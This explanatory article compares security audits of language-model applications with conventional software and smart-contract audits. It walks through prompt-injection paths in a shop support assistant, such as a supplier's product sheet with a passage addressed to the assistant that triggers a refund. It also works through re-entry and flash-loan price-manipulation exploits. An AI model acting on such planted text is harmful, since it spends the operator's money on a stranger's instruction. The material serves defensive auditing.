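# Security audits of language-model applications, compared with software and smart contract audits

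## What changes when a program contains a language model?

In a security audit, hired specialists look for ways an attacker could misuse a computer system and report what they find to its owner. Companies have bought such audits for conventional software for decades, and for smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that hold or move assets) for about ten years. More recently, they have begun to order them for products built on a language model, a program that takes text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. These products include support chatbots, email assistants and coding assistants. A language-model application is the whole product, including the model and the code, data and tools around it.

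Much of a language-model application is ordinary software with ordinary flaws. The new difficulties come from the model, which receives instructions and data as one text and can produce different outputs from the same text.

### One request, from message to refund

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a customer-support application as its running example. The application's functions look up a customer, check refund eligibility, issue credits and hand a case to a human. Functions like these, which let a model act outside the conversation, are called tools.

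Suppose a customer writes that order A173 arrived broken and asks for a refund. Before the model runs, ordinary code assembles a text called the context. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions about tone, duties and refund rules. A retrieval step then searches the company's stored documents for passages that match the request and adds the refund policy. The code also adds notes from the customer's earlier conversations, which are stored in memory, along with a description of each tool and the customer's message. For this request, the model can use only the context and what it learned in training. Even the previous message is unavailable to it unless the application includes that message again.

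The model's output may be a sentence for the customer or a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as the order lookup with the number A173. The model cannot run the lookup itself, so code outside it parses the output, recognises the tool call, runs the lookup, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. The next output might be a call to the refund tool, and the one after that a message to the customer that the money is on its way.

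Hydari and Iqbal write one round of this loop as S → Y → A → O → S′. The state S (goal, conversation, memory, tools and outside world) leads to an output Y, which the code parses into an action A. The action returns an observation O, which changes the state to S′. The observation depends on both the action and the outside world, so if a warehouse clerk edits an order between two runs, the same lookup returns a different result.

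Harang (2024) distinguishes three designs in *Practical LLM Security*, a talk based on his work testing language-model applications at the chip maker Nvidia. A plain chatbot makes one pass through the model per message. A retrieval application makes two passes in a fixed order, one for the search and one for the answer. In a tool-using application, or agent, the model's outputs determine how many passes there are and what happens in each, until one output signals the end. An agent's developer therefore cannot list in advance the steps a request will trigger.

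### Instructions and data in one sequence

Software splits the context into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each a number from a fixed vocabulary. The system prompt, the refund policy and the customer's complaint all end up in one sequence of numbers. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this as a single continuous stream, which developers divide with role tags that label each stretch as system text, user text or tool output. The tags are also meant to show which text takes priority. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) sets out an order in which the system prompt comes first, followed by the user, the conversation history and tool output.

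The tags are tokens like the rest of the input, so they don't enforce access control. Nothing in the model's arithmetic prevents text under a tool tag from influencing the output as strongly as text under a system tag. When the model follows the system prompt over conflicting text, it does so because developers trained it on conflicts of that kind. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how this training can fail, with the model internally giving more weight to the user's request than to the privileged instruction. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that model developers also fix the set of tags during training. A support application might need to rank the official refund policy above a customer's uploaded PDF, and there may be no tag for that.

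To test how much the tags matter, Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity, using identical passages under different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the tags' effect. They then stripped the tags from a short conversation about gardening and wrapped all of it in user tags. On average, the classifiers still rated the passages written like the model's own reasoning as 85% reasoning and only 2% user text, so the style of the writing had more influence than the tags. This case study covers one model, though they report the same pattern in others.

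Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and a carelessly written program runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the field's contents to the database separately from the command, so the database never runs them as a command. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes an earlier case in which callers could operate telephone switches by whistling, until AT&T moved the control signals to a separate channel. Nobody has found a way to separate instructions from data like this in a language model. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison with SQL injection is therefore dangerous, because a model only predicts the next token and there may never be a complete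 fix.

Researchers have tried to build a boundary between instructions and data into language models. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposed a formal definition of this separation and a test for it. The tester places an unrelated instruction once in the part of the input meant for instructions and once in the part meant for data, and a model that separates the two should carry it out only in the first case. None of the models in the study did so reliably. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changed how the model represents its input. Every token enters a model as a list of numbers, and ASIDE rotates that list by a fixed angle if the token belongs to data, so the distinction is present from the first layer. Across several small open models, the average success rate of planted instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on a harder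 one. These are real gains, but the rate on the harder benchmark is still too high for uses such as banking.

The rotation also depends on the developer knowing beforehand which inputs are data, as with a program that only summarises emails. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* points out that a message is not inherently data or an instruction, and gives the example of an email that is information in one context and a directive in another, even though the wording is identical. A support agent has to act on some of what it reads to be useful to the customer.

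It therefore matters a great deal whether a rule is stated in the prompt or enforced in code. If the system prompt says that refunds above $200 need a manager's approval, the model reads that rule alongside other text, and an attacker can add text that conflicts with it. Doing this with planted instructions is called prompt injection. If the refund function itself rejects such amounts without a manager's approval, nothing in the context can change that check.

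### Why the same input can give different outputs

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when it is high and concentrates them on the most likely tokens when it is low. A routine called the decoder then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the context, and the computation starts again.

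Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example with four candidates for the next step: looking up the order (scored 2.5), escalating the case (1.35), asking for clarification (1.0) and denying the request (−1.0). At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019 respectively, so about one run in fifty denies the request. The probability of a denial falls to 0.001 at temperature 0.5 and rises to 0.079 at temperature 2. Over a hundred independent runs at temperature 1, the probability of at least one denial is about 85%. An unlikely choice might only change a phrase in a chatbot, but in an agent it can change which tool runs and therefore the state from which all later steps follow.

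Setting the temperature to zero makes the decoder take the top-scoring token every time, which reduces variation between runs but does not eliminate it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 runs of one question about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave his birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City.

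The variation comes from the servers. Computers round the results of long sums, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and that order depends on how many other users' requests the server is processing in the same batch. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can reverse their ranking. After the company rewrote the routines to add in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test job took 42 seconds instead of the default 26. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the batch effect as a continuing problem.

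How often a model's output varies for the same input depends on the model and the host. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that, at temperature zero, the commercial model gpt-4o-mini varied about a quarter of the time and a smaller open model varied less than a tenth of the time. Some models do not offer this setting, including GPT-5 (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025). *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may also replace a model without changing its name.

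A run can still be repeated in principle. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same context, numerical conditions and random seed produce the same tokens. But an auditor who uses the model through a provider's interface controls few of these factors.

### A smart contract, for contrast

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share and update by agreed rules. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain. Ethereum's *Introduction to smart contracts* describes one as code and data at a particular address, with its own balance. People use a contract by sending it transactions, each of which calls one of its functions.

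The guide's example is a vending machine. On deployment, the code records who deployed it as the owner and sets the stock at 100 cupcakes. The purchase function moves cupcakes to the buyer only if the buyer has sent at least one ether (Ethereum's currency) per cupcake and enough cupcakes remain. The refill function works only if the caller is the owner. If any of these conditions is not met, the whole transaction fails and the state stays as it was. Every computer that verifies the transaction has to reach the same result for the network to agree on the ledger, so a contract cannot fetch a web page directly. It gets outside facts through an oracle, a service that writes them onto the chain.

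(The example also has no function for taking the ether out again. Someone who deployed it as printed would sell cupcakes and never see the money.)

Attackers can easily inspect smart contracts. Anyone can call the public functions in any order, and Consensys' *the smart contract security mindset* reminds developers that even data marked "private" can be read. Publishing source code is a norm on Ethereum, according to *smart contract security*, an overview of the network's defences, although users cannot easily confirm that the code they are using is the code somebody reviewed. *Introduction to Smart Contract Security 1* (2025), from the EEA, an industry alliance, says that attackers have time to search for flaws because the code is open and nobody can quietly update it.

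Mistakes in smart contracts tend to be permanent. Osterrieder (2026), in *smart contracts mini lecture*, lists the $60 million that an attacker took in 2016 from the DAO, an investment fund run by a contract, and the $150 million that an accidental self-destruct froze in the Parity wallet. The DAO's code ran as written, but its developers had not intended that result. Ethereum's users reversed the theft by changing the rules of the whole chain, and the dispute split the network in two. Developers can make a contract easier to change if they plan for it. Rickard, in *Smart Contract Immutability*, points to contracts that call replaceable code at another address, and to the Solana blockchain, where developers can mark a program as upgradable.

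### What "AI security audit" can mean

The term "security audit" is used for four kinds of work. In a code audit, specialists read the source code to find flaws. In a penetration test, they attack a running system with the owner's permission. In red teaming, they start from an adversary's goal, such as stealing the customer list, and pursue it by whatever route works, though in AI the term now covers almost any attempt to make a model misbehave. A compliance audit compares an organisation's controls and records with a written standard, so an organisation can pass one without anyone having attacked its product. One such standard is ETSI TS 104 223, a European set of baseline security requirements for AI systems.

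The phrase "AI security audit" has no agreed definition, and firms can use it for any of the four. The usual offer seems to be a penetration test of the application plus red teaming of the model's inputs, sometimes with a review of code and configuration. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, guidance from a volunteer community for software security, also treats conventional penetration testing and simulated attacks on the model as separate strategies, and recommends combining them for agents. A client should ask which of these services the price includes.

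An audit should also specify whether it tests the model alone or the whole application. The company that trained a model tests it for behaviour that would matter in any product, and may publish the results, but those results cannot cover a refund tool that the company has never seen. Harang likewise distinguishes attacks on a model alone, such as poisoning its training data or copying its weights (the numbers that training produces), from attacks on the system around it. Most of the problems he lists from deployed systems are of the second kind: documents with the wrong access permissions, logs that store private text, and tools that run whatever code the model outputs. Many of them would remain even with a better model. Testing the model alone can also overstate the application's risk, because it misses the filters that the application puts in front of the model. OWASP AI Exchange therefore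 tells testers to send attacks through the application's own interface, with the same prompts, tools and permissions as in production.

The three kinds of target compare as follows.

| Target | Determinism | Specification | Access to source | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional software | Mostly exact; timing and outside data cause exceptions | Documents and tests, rarely complete | Depends on the client | The owner can patch it and restore backups; leaked data stays leaked |
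| Smart contract | Exact: same state and transaction, same result | Exact code; the intention behind it is often only in prose | Usually public | Hard or impossible unless the developer planned for upgrades |
| Language-model application | Outputs can vary, even at temperature zero | Exact for the surrounding code; ordinary language for the model | The client's code and prompts; often not the model's weights | Prompts and code are easy to change; sent emails and leaked data do not come back |

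## How are conventional software and smart contracts audited?

Auditors of conventional software usually attack a running system that shares networks and data with other systems, so much of their procedure concerns permission and safety. Smart contract auditors can run the whole program on their own machines, where breaking it does no harm. They spend more of their effort defining what the program must never do and then searching for ways to make it do those things.

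### Agreed targets

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as SP 800-115, sets out the conventional procedure for security testing. It divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and testers still work in roughly that order.

Before testing begins, the client and the testers write a plan that lists the network addresses of the systems the testers may and may not touch. A client might exclude its payroll database because an outage there would cost too much. If another company hosts part of the system, that company usually has to agree in writing as well. The plan also sets out forbidden actions, working hours, how to handle any data the testers collect, and whom to call if something breaks. It gives the addresses the attacks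 will come from, so that the client's staff can tell the test from a real intrusion. Scarfone and colleagues advise the testers to stop work on the affected systems if a real intrusion occurs during the test.

The parties also agree on how much the testers will know. In a black-box test they have no source code, in a white-box test they read it, and a grey-box test mixes the two. Testers normally work from outside the network before they work from inside, because once they have seen the internal layout they can no longer imitate an outsider. Some clients keep the test secret from their own technical staff to see how the staff respond. Secret tests cost more and find fewer flaws, since the testers have to move slowly to avoid notice and tend to use the first easy way in that they find.

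### Reading and scanning

OWASP's *Web Security Testing Guide*, a free manual for testing web applications, divides code review into two steps in its chapter *The Web Security Testing Framework*. The developers first walk the security team through the code and explain why they built it as they did. The team then examines the code against checklists of business requirements, common flaws and the programming language's known weak points.

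OWASP holds that code review returns far more for the time spent than any other method and depends least on the reviewer's skill. It calls penetration testing "generally inefficient at finding bugs" and says it should come last, as a check on what the earlier steps missed. The chapter gives no figures to support this ranking. Scarfone and colleagues agree that white-box methods are more efficient for custom software, but they point to flaws that reading the source cannot reveal, such as those in the interfaces between components or in how the program was installed. For example, good code can be deployed with a default administrator password.

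Two kinds of scanner speed up the search. A static scanner reads code without running it and reports suspicious patterns, such as those open to SQL injection. A dynamic scanner sends requests to the running application and compares the responses with signatures of known flaws. Scarfone and colleagues warn that signature-based scanners often report flaws that do not exist and miss ones that do. A scanner may also rate several flaws as minor when an attacker could combine them into something serious. It may flag a file server for sending passwords unencrypted even though the server is public and uses no passwords.

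*Foreword*, Keary's 2013 introduction to the OWASP manual, gives a more basic reason for caution. Vendors design these tools for applications in general, but in his experience the most serious flaws lie deep in an application's own business logic. Scans run quickly, but someone has to investigate every alarm.

### Exploitation by hand

Suppose an online shop displays a customer's invoice at a web address ending in 1041. A tester logs in as that customer, changes the number to 1042 and receives another customer's invoice. A generic scanner could easily miss this flaw, because the page looks normal unless you know whose invoice it is. The latest version of OWASP's manual, the *WSTG*, includes tests for this kind of flaw under authorisation, which is one of its twelve groups of tests. Other groups cover logins, sessions, input handling, cryptography and business logic.

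Scarfone and colleagues treat attempts like this as the central part of a penetration test. Scanning shows only that a flaw may exist, and a successful attack confirms it. Few attacks give a tester full control at once. An attack may instead reveal a password or the name of an internal server, which the tester takes back to the discovery phase to look for the next way in. Because testing can happen on live systems, the plan may require testers to stop just before a step that would do damage. Testers log each command with its time and target, partly so they can respond if they are blamed for a failure of the client's systems during the test.

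### The report and the retest

OWASP's *Reporting*, from an earlier edition of the manual, recommends a report in three parts that the client can hand to different readers. The first is a single page for managers on what is wrong and how to fix it, which should also make clear that the testers do not know what a flaw would cost the business. The second part records the scope, dates, targets and every limitation the testers encountered. The third contains the technical findings, each with the affected item, evidence such as screenshots, a severity rating and a way to fix it.

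Scarfone and colleagues ask testers to look for the causes of individual flaws as well as the flaws themselves. Ten unpatched servers, for example, each need a patch, but they also suggest that the client has no working process for patching.

After the client makes repairs, the testers repeat their attacks. According to Scarfone and colleagues, a retest can verify a repair only if it mirrors the original test exactly. This is easy for the invoice flaw, since the tester requests number 1042 again and should now get an error. The retest doesn't cover flaws that the first test missed. Unlike attackers, testers have a deadline, and Keary points out that an application can fail in infinitely many ways, so nobody can try them all.

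### From a frozen commit to an invariant

A smart contract audit starts from a commit, a snapshot of the code that version-control software identifies by a unique string of characters. The client lists the files in scope and freezes the code at that commit, because the auditors' conclusions may not hold if developers keep editing it. Readers can also infer from the list what the audit did not cover, which often includes the website people use to interact with the contract and the storage of the owner's keys.

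The auditors next read the documentation and question the developers to learn what the contract is for. They write these intentions down as invariants, properties that must hold in every state the program can reach. For a vault in which people deposit ether, an obvious one is

V ≥ Σ b(i)

where V is the ether the vault holds and b(i) is the balance it has recorded for depositor i. The vault may hold more than it owes, because people sometimes send ether to the wrong place, but it must never hold less.

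Ideally, at least two auditors then review the code line by line. For each function, they ask who may call it, which stored values it changes, which other contracts it calls, and whom its rounding favours. Human reviewers can notice when code contradicts an intention that nobody has written as a formula, such as when it charges a 3% fee but the documentation gives 0.3%. However, they get tired and have trouble spotting flaws that depend on several functions in different files.

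### A vault that pays before it records

The vault's withdrawal function has four steps:

1. Read the caller's recorded balance.
2. Stop if that balance is zero.
3. Send that amount of ether to the caller.
4. Set the caller's recorded balance to zero.

This works for an ordinary customer, but the caller may itself be a contract, and a contract can run code when it receives ether. That code can call the withdrawal function again while the first call is still at step 3, which auditors call re-entry. The recorded balance has not changed yet, so the vault pays a second time.

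The vault holds 11 ether, of which 10 belong to other people and 1 to the attacker.

| Moment | Ether in the vault | Recorded for the attacker | Recorded for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| After the 1st payment | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| After the 2nd payment | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| After the 11th payment | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| After all calls have finished | 0 | 0 | 10 |

After the eleventh payment the vault is empty, and the attacker's contract stops calling it. The eleven unfinished calls complete in reverse order, each setting the attacker's balance to zero. The attacker has 11 ether, and the vault still records 10 ether for the other users but holds none. This violates the invariant, which would require 0 ≥ 10.

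The same invariant also fails briefly during every legitimate withdrawal, between steps 3 and 4, when the vault has paid but has not yet recorded the payment. This is harmless unless other code runs in that gap, but step 3 runs the recipient's code there. The 2016 theft from the DAO also used re-entry.

(Small details decide whether the attack works. If step 4 subtracted the payment instead of writing zero, current versions of Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, would raise an error as soon as the balance went below zero. The theft would fail, and the developers might never learn how lucky they had been.)

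### Finding the flaw with tools

*Slither* (Feist, 2019) describes a static analysis tool from the security firm Trail of Bits. The tool translates Solidity code into a language with fewer kinds of instruction, in which every assignment creates a new version of a variable. This makes it easier to trace where a value came from and where attacker-controlled data goes. Routines called detectors then search the translated code for known patterns. In the vault, the pattern is a function that reads a balance, calls an outside contract, and then changes the balance.

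*Vulnerabilities of smart contracts and mitigation schemes* (2024) reports that Slither flagged a re-entry flaw in the share-selling function of a sample marketplace contract. Slither had 93 detectors in late 2024, according to *Leveraging Slither and Interval Analysis to build a Static Analysis Tool* (2024). Feist reports that it was faster and more robust than competing tools, with a better balance between detections and false alarms. The firm that built Slither ran that evaluation, which included a manual review of results for 1,000 of the most used contracts.

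Static analysis takes little effort to repeat after every edit, and it covers code that the tests don't run. But it can flag an external call that is harmless because the called contract cannot call back. General detectors also cannot catch a wrong fee where 0.3% was intended, because they have no record of the intended value.

Fuzzing tests the running program instead. Echidna and Medusa, both from Trail of Bits, and the developer toolkit Foundry can generate long sequences of transactions with random callers and amounts, checking the invariants as they go. A plain account runs no code when it receives ether, so a fuzzer that sends transactions only from plain accounts will never trigger re-entry. The auditor therefore adds a test contract that calls the vault back a random number of times whenever it receives ether.

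Eventually, a random sequence of deposits and withdrawals leaves less ether in the vault than the records require. The fuzzer then removes transactions that aren't needed to reproduce the failure. Three might remain: another user deposits 10 ether, the test contract deposits 1, and the test contract withdraws with a single re-entry. The vault pays out 2 ether instead of 1, leaving 9 when the records require 10. Replaying these three transactions from the same starting state gives the same result, so anyone can confirm that the flaw exists.

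A fuzzing run that finds no failures is harder to interpret. It may have tried millions of sequences without reaching a dangerous one, and it checks only the invariants someone wrote. Random search is unlikely to reach a branch that requires one exact number out of 2²⁵⁶, although fuzzers reduce this problem by reusing constants from the code.

Symbolic execution deals with such branches by treating the input as an unknown. If a branch runs only when 3x + 7 = 1000, the tool passes the equation to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, and gets x = 331. It follows each path through the code and uses the solver to check whether any input on that path leads to a violation. Twenty independent yes-or-no branches in a row produce 2²⁰ paths, just over a million, and loops add more with each pass. Auditors therefore limit the number of loop passes and transactions,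 and the tool will miss a flaw that takes more of either to trigger.

Formal verification aims at a mathematical proof that the program satisfies a written specification. With the Certora Prover, from the company Certora, an auditor writes rules in a special language. The tool translates the rules and the compiled contract into logical formulas, and solvers search for any state and input that break a rule. An invariant I needs a proof by induction, which has two parts:

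- I(s₀)
- for every state s, function f and input x, if I(s) then I(f(s, x))

The first part means that the invariant holds in s₀, the state right after deployment. The second means that if the invariant holds before a function call, it also holds afterwards. Together they imply that the invariant holds after any number of calls, which no amount of random testing can establish.

For the vault, the second part fails at the withdrawal function if the auditor has modelled step 3 as a call to code that may call back. If the model assumes that the recipient does nothing, the tool can produce a valid proof for the flawed vault. Loops need similar care because the auditor may have to assume that they stop after a fixed number of passes. Sometimes the tool returns a counterexample that starts from a state the contract can never reach, and the auditor has to add invariants to exclude that state. The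 tool may also run out of time on complicated code.

The specification can be incomplete too. A vault that rejects every withdrawal satisfies V ≥ Σ b(i), so a useful specification must also require that depositors can withdraw their ether.

### The repair and its review

The developers can repair the vault by swapping steps 3 and 4. The function then reads the balance, sets it to zero and sends the ether. When the attacker's contract calls back, its recorded balance is already zero, so step 2 stops the second call. The attacker gets back at most their own 1 ether. Solidity developers call this order "checks, effects, interactions".

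Many developers also add a lock, a stored flag that blocks a second call until the first has finished. A lock on the withdrawal function alone would not have protected the original vault if another function let users transfer recorded balances to each other. During the payment, the attacker could have moved the recorded 1 ether to an accomplice, who would then have withdrawn it a second time.

The audit report names the commit and files audited. For each finding, it gives a location, an attack scenario, a severity and a recommended change. The client then repairs the flaw, disputes it or accepts the risk, and the auditors add that response to the report. They examine each repair as a set of changes to the frozen commit. For the vault, they would replay the fuzzer's three transactions and then run the whole fuzzing campaign again, because a repair can introduce a new flaw.

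This second review normally covers only the repairs. If the developers add a feature in the same week, they deploy it without review under the audited contract's name. Users can check for this by compiling the final reviewed commit with the published settings and comparing the result with the code on the blockchain, but few are likely to know how.

### Correct code and an exploitable price

Some contracts lose money even though every line does what its author intended. For example, a lending contract might accept a token as collateral and lend up to 75% of its value in digital dollars. It reads the token's current price from an exchange contract. The exchange holds a pool of tokens and a pool of dollars, and it keeps the product of the two amounts constant in every trade (ignoring fees). With 1,000 tokens and 100,000 dollars in the pools, the product is 100 million and the price is 100 dollars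 per token.

An attacker pays 100,000 dollars into the exchange. The dollar pool grows to 200,000, so the token pool has to shrink to 500 to preserve the product, and the attacker receives the other 500 tokens. The price is now 200,000 / 500 = 400 dollars. The attacker deposits the 500 tokens with the lending contract, which values them at 200,000 dollars and lends 150,000. The attacker never repays the loan and keeps a profit of 50,000 dollars. Once other traders have brought the price back to 100, the lender has tokens worth 50,000 dollars in place of the 150,000 it lent.

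The attacker needs no starting money. Some contracts offer flash loans, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction or the whole transaction reverses. The attacker can borrow the first 100,000 dollars, carry out both steps and repay the loan from the 150,000.

A line-by-line review of either contract would find no arithmetic errors. The exchange preserved its product, and the lending contract multiplied correctly and stayed within its 75% limit. A fuzzer that tests the lending contract alone, with an invented price, will find every loan properly covered at that price. The auditors need to include the exchange in the test and measure the collateral against a price that the attacker cannot move. They also have to work out how much it costs to move the price and how much somebody could borrow by doing so, neither of which is in the code.

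Developers can have the lending contract use an average price over, say, half an hour, so that a jump within one transaction has no effect on it. But the average lags behind a real crash, so the contract keeps lending against collateral that has already lost its value. Developers can also combine prices from several exchanges, which makes manipulation more expensive but still possible. Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain, combined prices this way. In October 2022 a trader pushed up the price of the platform's own thinly traded token on the exchanges that supplied its price feed, and withdrew roughly $110 million against the inflated value.

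### Contests and bounties

A client can pay a few named auditors for their time, or hold a public contest in which anyone can review the frozen code for a fixed period and compete for a share of a fixed prize fund. Platforms such as Code4rena and Sherlock have run many such contests. Participants submit findings, and judges decide which are valid and how serious they are. People who report the same flaw usually share the reward, so a participant earns most by finding a serious flaw that everyone else missed.

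Contests bring in people with unusual specialities whom the client would not have known to hire. But no participant has to read any particular file, and most will look where they expect to find flaws that earn prize money. Some clients therefore hire auditors first and hold a contest afterwards, so that the prize fund doesn't go to flaws that a routine review would have caught.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws in a system already in use. Companies run them for websites, with rules about targets and forbidden actions much like those in a penetration-test plan. Rewards for smart contract flaws can be very large, because the finder could often steal the contract's funds instead. Wormhole, a service that moves assets between blockchains, paid $10 million for one report in 2022.

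A bounty attracts researchers only while the reward seems worth the effort, and if a month passes without a report, the owner cannot tell whether the code is sound or nobody looked. The owner also needs a way to act on reports. If nobody can pause or upgrade the contract, the developers may be able to do little more than publicly warn users to withdraw their money, and attackers can learn from that warning where to look.

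## How is an audit of a language-model application scoped?

Smart contract auditors can begin with a commit and a list of files, because those files contain almost everything the program can do. The behavior of a language-model application also depends on a model that usually belongs to another company, documents that people keep editing, and future emails from strangers. The client and the auditors therefore have to agree on what they want to protect, from whom, and which version of each part they will test. The *LLM Pentesting Checklist* (2026) from 7ASecurity, a firm that sells such tests, describes the result of testing without this agreement as noise, meaning findings that the client cannot act on.

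### A shop's support assistant

Take an online shop that answers its customers' emails with an assistant. The model is hosted, which means that it runs on its provider's servers. For each email, the shop's code assembles a context from the system prompt, the email and any stored notes about that customer. The model can then call four tools:

- look up an order
- search a store of documents that the shop shares with its suppliers, which holds the refund policy, product sheets and staff notes
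- reply to the sender
- refund up to 200 dollars to the card that paid for the order

After each conversation, the model writes a short note about the customer, and the code saves it under the customer's email address for the next conversation.

The phrase "up to 200 dollars" already needs a question. If the refund function checks only the amount of each call, ten calls of 200 dollars will all pass, even on an order that cost 50. The client probably means that the total refunded on an order must stay within both 200 dollars and the price paid:

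R(o) ≤ min(200, P(o))

Here R(o) is the total refunded on order o, and P(o) is what the customer paid for it. This is the same kind of invariant as the vault's, and an auditor can check it in the payment records without reading the model's output.

The formula doesn't cover everything the shop cares about. It allows a full refund to a customer whose 150-dollar vase arrived intact. If that customer lied about the damage and a human clerk would have believed the lie, the shop has an ordinary fraud problem. If the refund policy requires a photograph and the customer's email got the model to skip that step, the customer is an attacker who has manipulated the model's context. The client has to decide which of these counts as a failure. The testers also have to know what happened to each order, so they need orders whose history they invented.

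Most prohibited outcomes have to take this form, because the wording of a correct reply varies from run to run. The security firm NVISO describes the approach as bounding behaviour instead of asserting exact outputs. For the shop, one bound is that no reply may contain another customer's data or a staff note. Another is that only the customer may influence what the assistant stores about them. A false promise about the returns policy is harder to include, because someone has to judge whether a sentence amounts to a promise.

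### Building the threat model

A threat model is a map of assets, attackers, data flows and trust boundaries, which are the places where data passes between parts that different people control. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the threat model as the choice on which all the others depend, because it determines which tests are fair and how testers should judge the results. Its example is an office assistant that can read and send email. A threat model for an attacker who hides instructions in a message would be little help in testing whether the same assistant might destroy company systems while working for a well-meaning user.

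For the shop, the auditors first list every source of text that an outsider can influence.

| Source | Who can influence it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and attachments | Anyone with an email address | When the email arrives |
| Order details, such as the delivery note | Anyone who places an order | When the model looks up the order |
| Shared documents | Suppliers and staff | When a search matches them |
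| Memory notes | Anyone whose earlier emails led to a note | The next time that customer writes |

The delivery note is easy to overlook. Customers type it into the shop's website, perhaps months before they email, and the model later receives it in a tool result that looks like the shop's own data.

The second list has every action or output that can do harm. The assistant can pay a refund, send a reply or write a memory note. Looking up orders and searching documents only retrieve text, but they matter because the assistant can send that text out in a reply.

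The auditors then draw the paths between the two lists. In a lending contract, they can trace from the code which callers reach which functions. The assistant's four sources all enter the same context, where any of them may influence any of the three outputs, so the auditors start with 4 × 3 = 12 paths and cross out only those that code blocks. A sentence in the system prompt doesn't block any of them. Code that leaves a path open may still change its value to an attacker. For example, refunds go back to the original card, so a supplier who triggers them costs the shop money but earns nothing, unless the supplier is also a customer.

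One of the twelve paths runs from a supplier's document to a refund:

1. The supplier uploads a product sheet with an extra passage addressed to the assistant.
2. The shop's software cuts the sheet into passages and adds them to the search index.
3. A customer asks about the product, and the search puts the extra passage into the context.
4. The model's next output is a call to the refund tool.
5. The refund function checks the amount and pays.

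The shop can stop the attack at each step, and the testers can check each step separately. OWASP AI Exchange recommends that testers upload the document through the real process, confirm that a search finds it, and only then test whether the model acts on it. If they paste the passage straight into the prompt, they skip the first three steps and may report an attack that could never have reached the prompt.

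Paths through memory take longer to have an effect. A note that the model writes after Monday's email can affect a refund on Friday, when the original email is no longer in the context. The code files notes by sender address, which attackers can forge if the mail server doesn't check it. The auditors therefore have to ask about the mail server's settings, which few people would consider part of an AI audit.

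Some paths don't appear in the prompt. To save money, an application may cache its answers and reuse them for similar questions. NVISO demonstrated attacks on caches that fail to keep users' data separate, and describes such a vulnerability in LiteLLM, software that applications use to call models. If the shop had such a cache, one customer could receive an answer written for another even if the model made no mistake.

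Published frameworks can help auditors find parts of an application they have missed. Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a framework with seven layers, from the model up to the systems around the application, and a tool that applies it to source code automatically. Its author helped build the tool, so the favourable account of it needs some caution. Its criticism of conventional scanners is fair, however, because they recognise a web address and a database connection but cannot detect a chain of injected text running between them. Auditors still have to ask about details that no framework includes, such as whether a particular shop lets its suppliers upload documents. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) likewise starts from the particular product. Its threat model of the Comet browser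 treats the user's computer and the company's servers as two zones, and the assistant's tools as the data paths between them.

### Fixing the versions

A smart contract auditor can record the audited version in a line or two. For the assistant, the auditor must record the model's exact name and settings, the system prompt, the application's code, the tool descriptions, and the contents of memory at the start of the test, and keep a copy of the document store with its search settings.

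A provider may replace a hosted model without changing its name, so the testers should log the date and time of each run. Some providers offer both a fixed, dated version and a general name for the newest one, and the testers should use whichever the shop uses. They can also send the same small set of emails at the start and end of the audit. A large difference in the results suggests that something changed, though a small one may be chance.

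Testing changes the assistant's memory. If the assistant saves a note after the first hostile email that this customer tries to trick it, every later attack from the same address is less likely to succeed. Testers should therefore restore the same memory before each run, unless they want to study how notes build up over time. A smart contract fuzzer does the equivalent when it returns to a known starting state.

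Clients often want an audit before they have finished building. 7ASecurity suggests testing the stable parts, such as the connection to the model and the data sources already in place. The threat model should then mark every path through the unfinished parts as untested.

### How much the testers may see

A black-box tester of the assistant has only an email address. Black-box testing shows what a stranger can achieve but gives little evidence of why an attack failed. The search may never have found the supplier's document, a filter may have removed the passage, or the model may have read it and answered normally. Apparent successes can also mislead, because the model sometimes writes that a refund is on its way without having called the refund tool. A tester who cannot see the payment records might then report a theft that never happened.

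Black-box testers also spend part of their time finding out things the client could have told them. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to a draft OWASP red-teaming manual, gives the example of inferring which family of models an application uses from how it refuses unsafe requests.

In a grey-box test, the client typically provides the system prompt, the tool descriptions, and logs that show each context and tool call. The testers can then find the step at which an attack stopped and work on it. White-box access adds the source code, the configuration and the document store. If the order lookup never checks that the order belongs to the sender, a black-box tester might need many emails to obtain another customer's order, or might never obtain one because the model refuses every time. Someone reading the function would quickly see that the check is missing.

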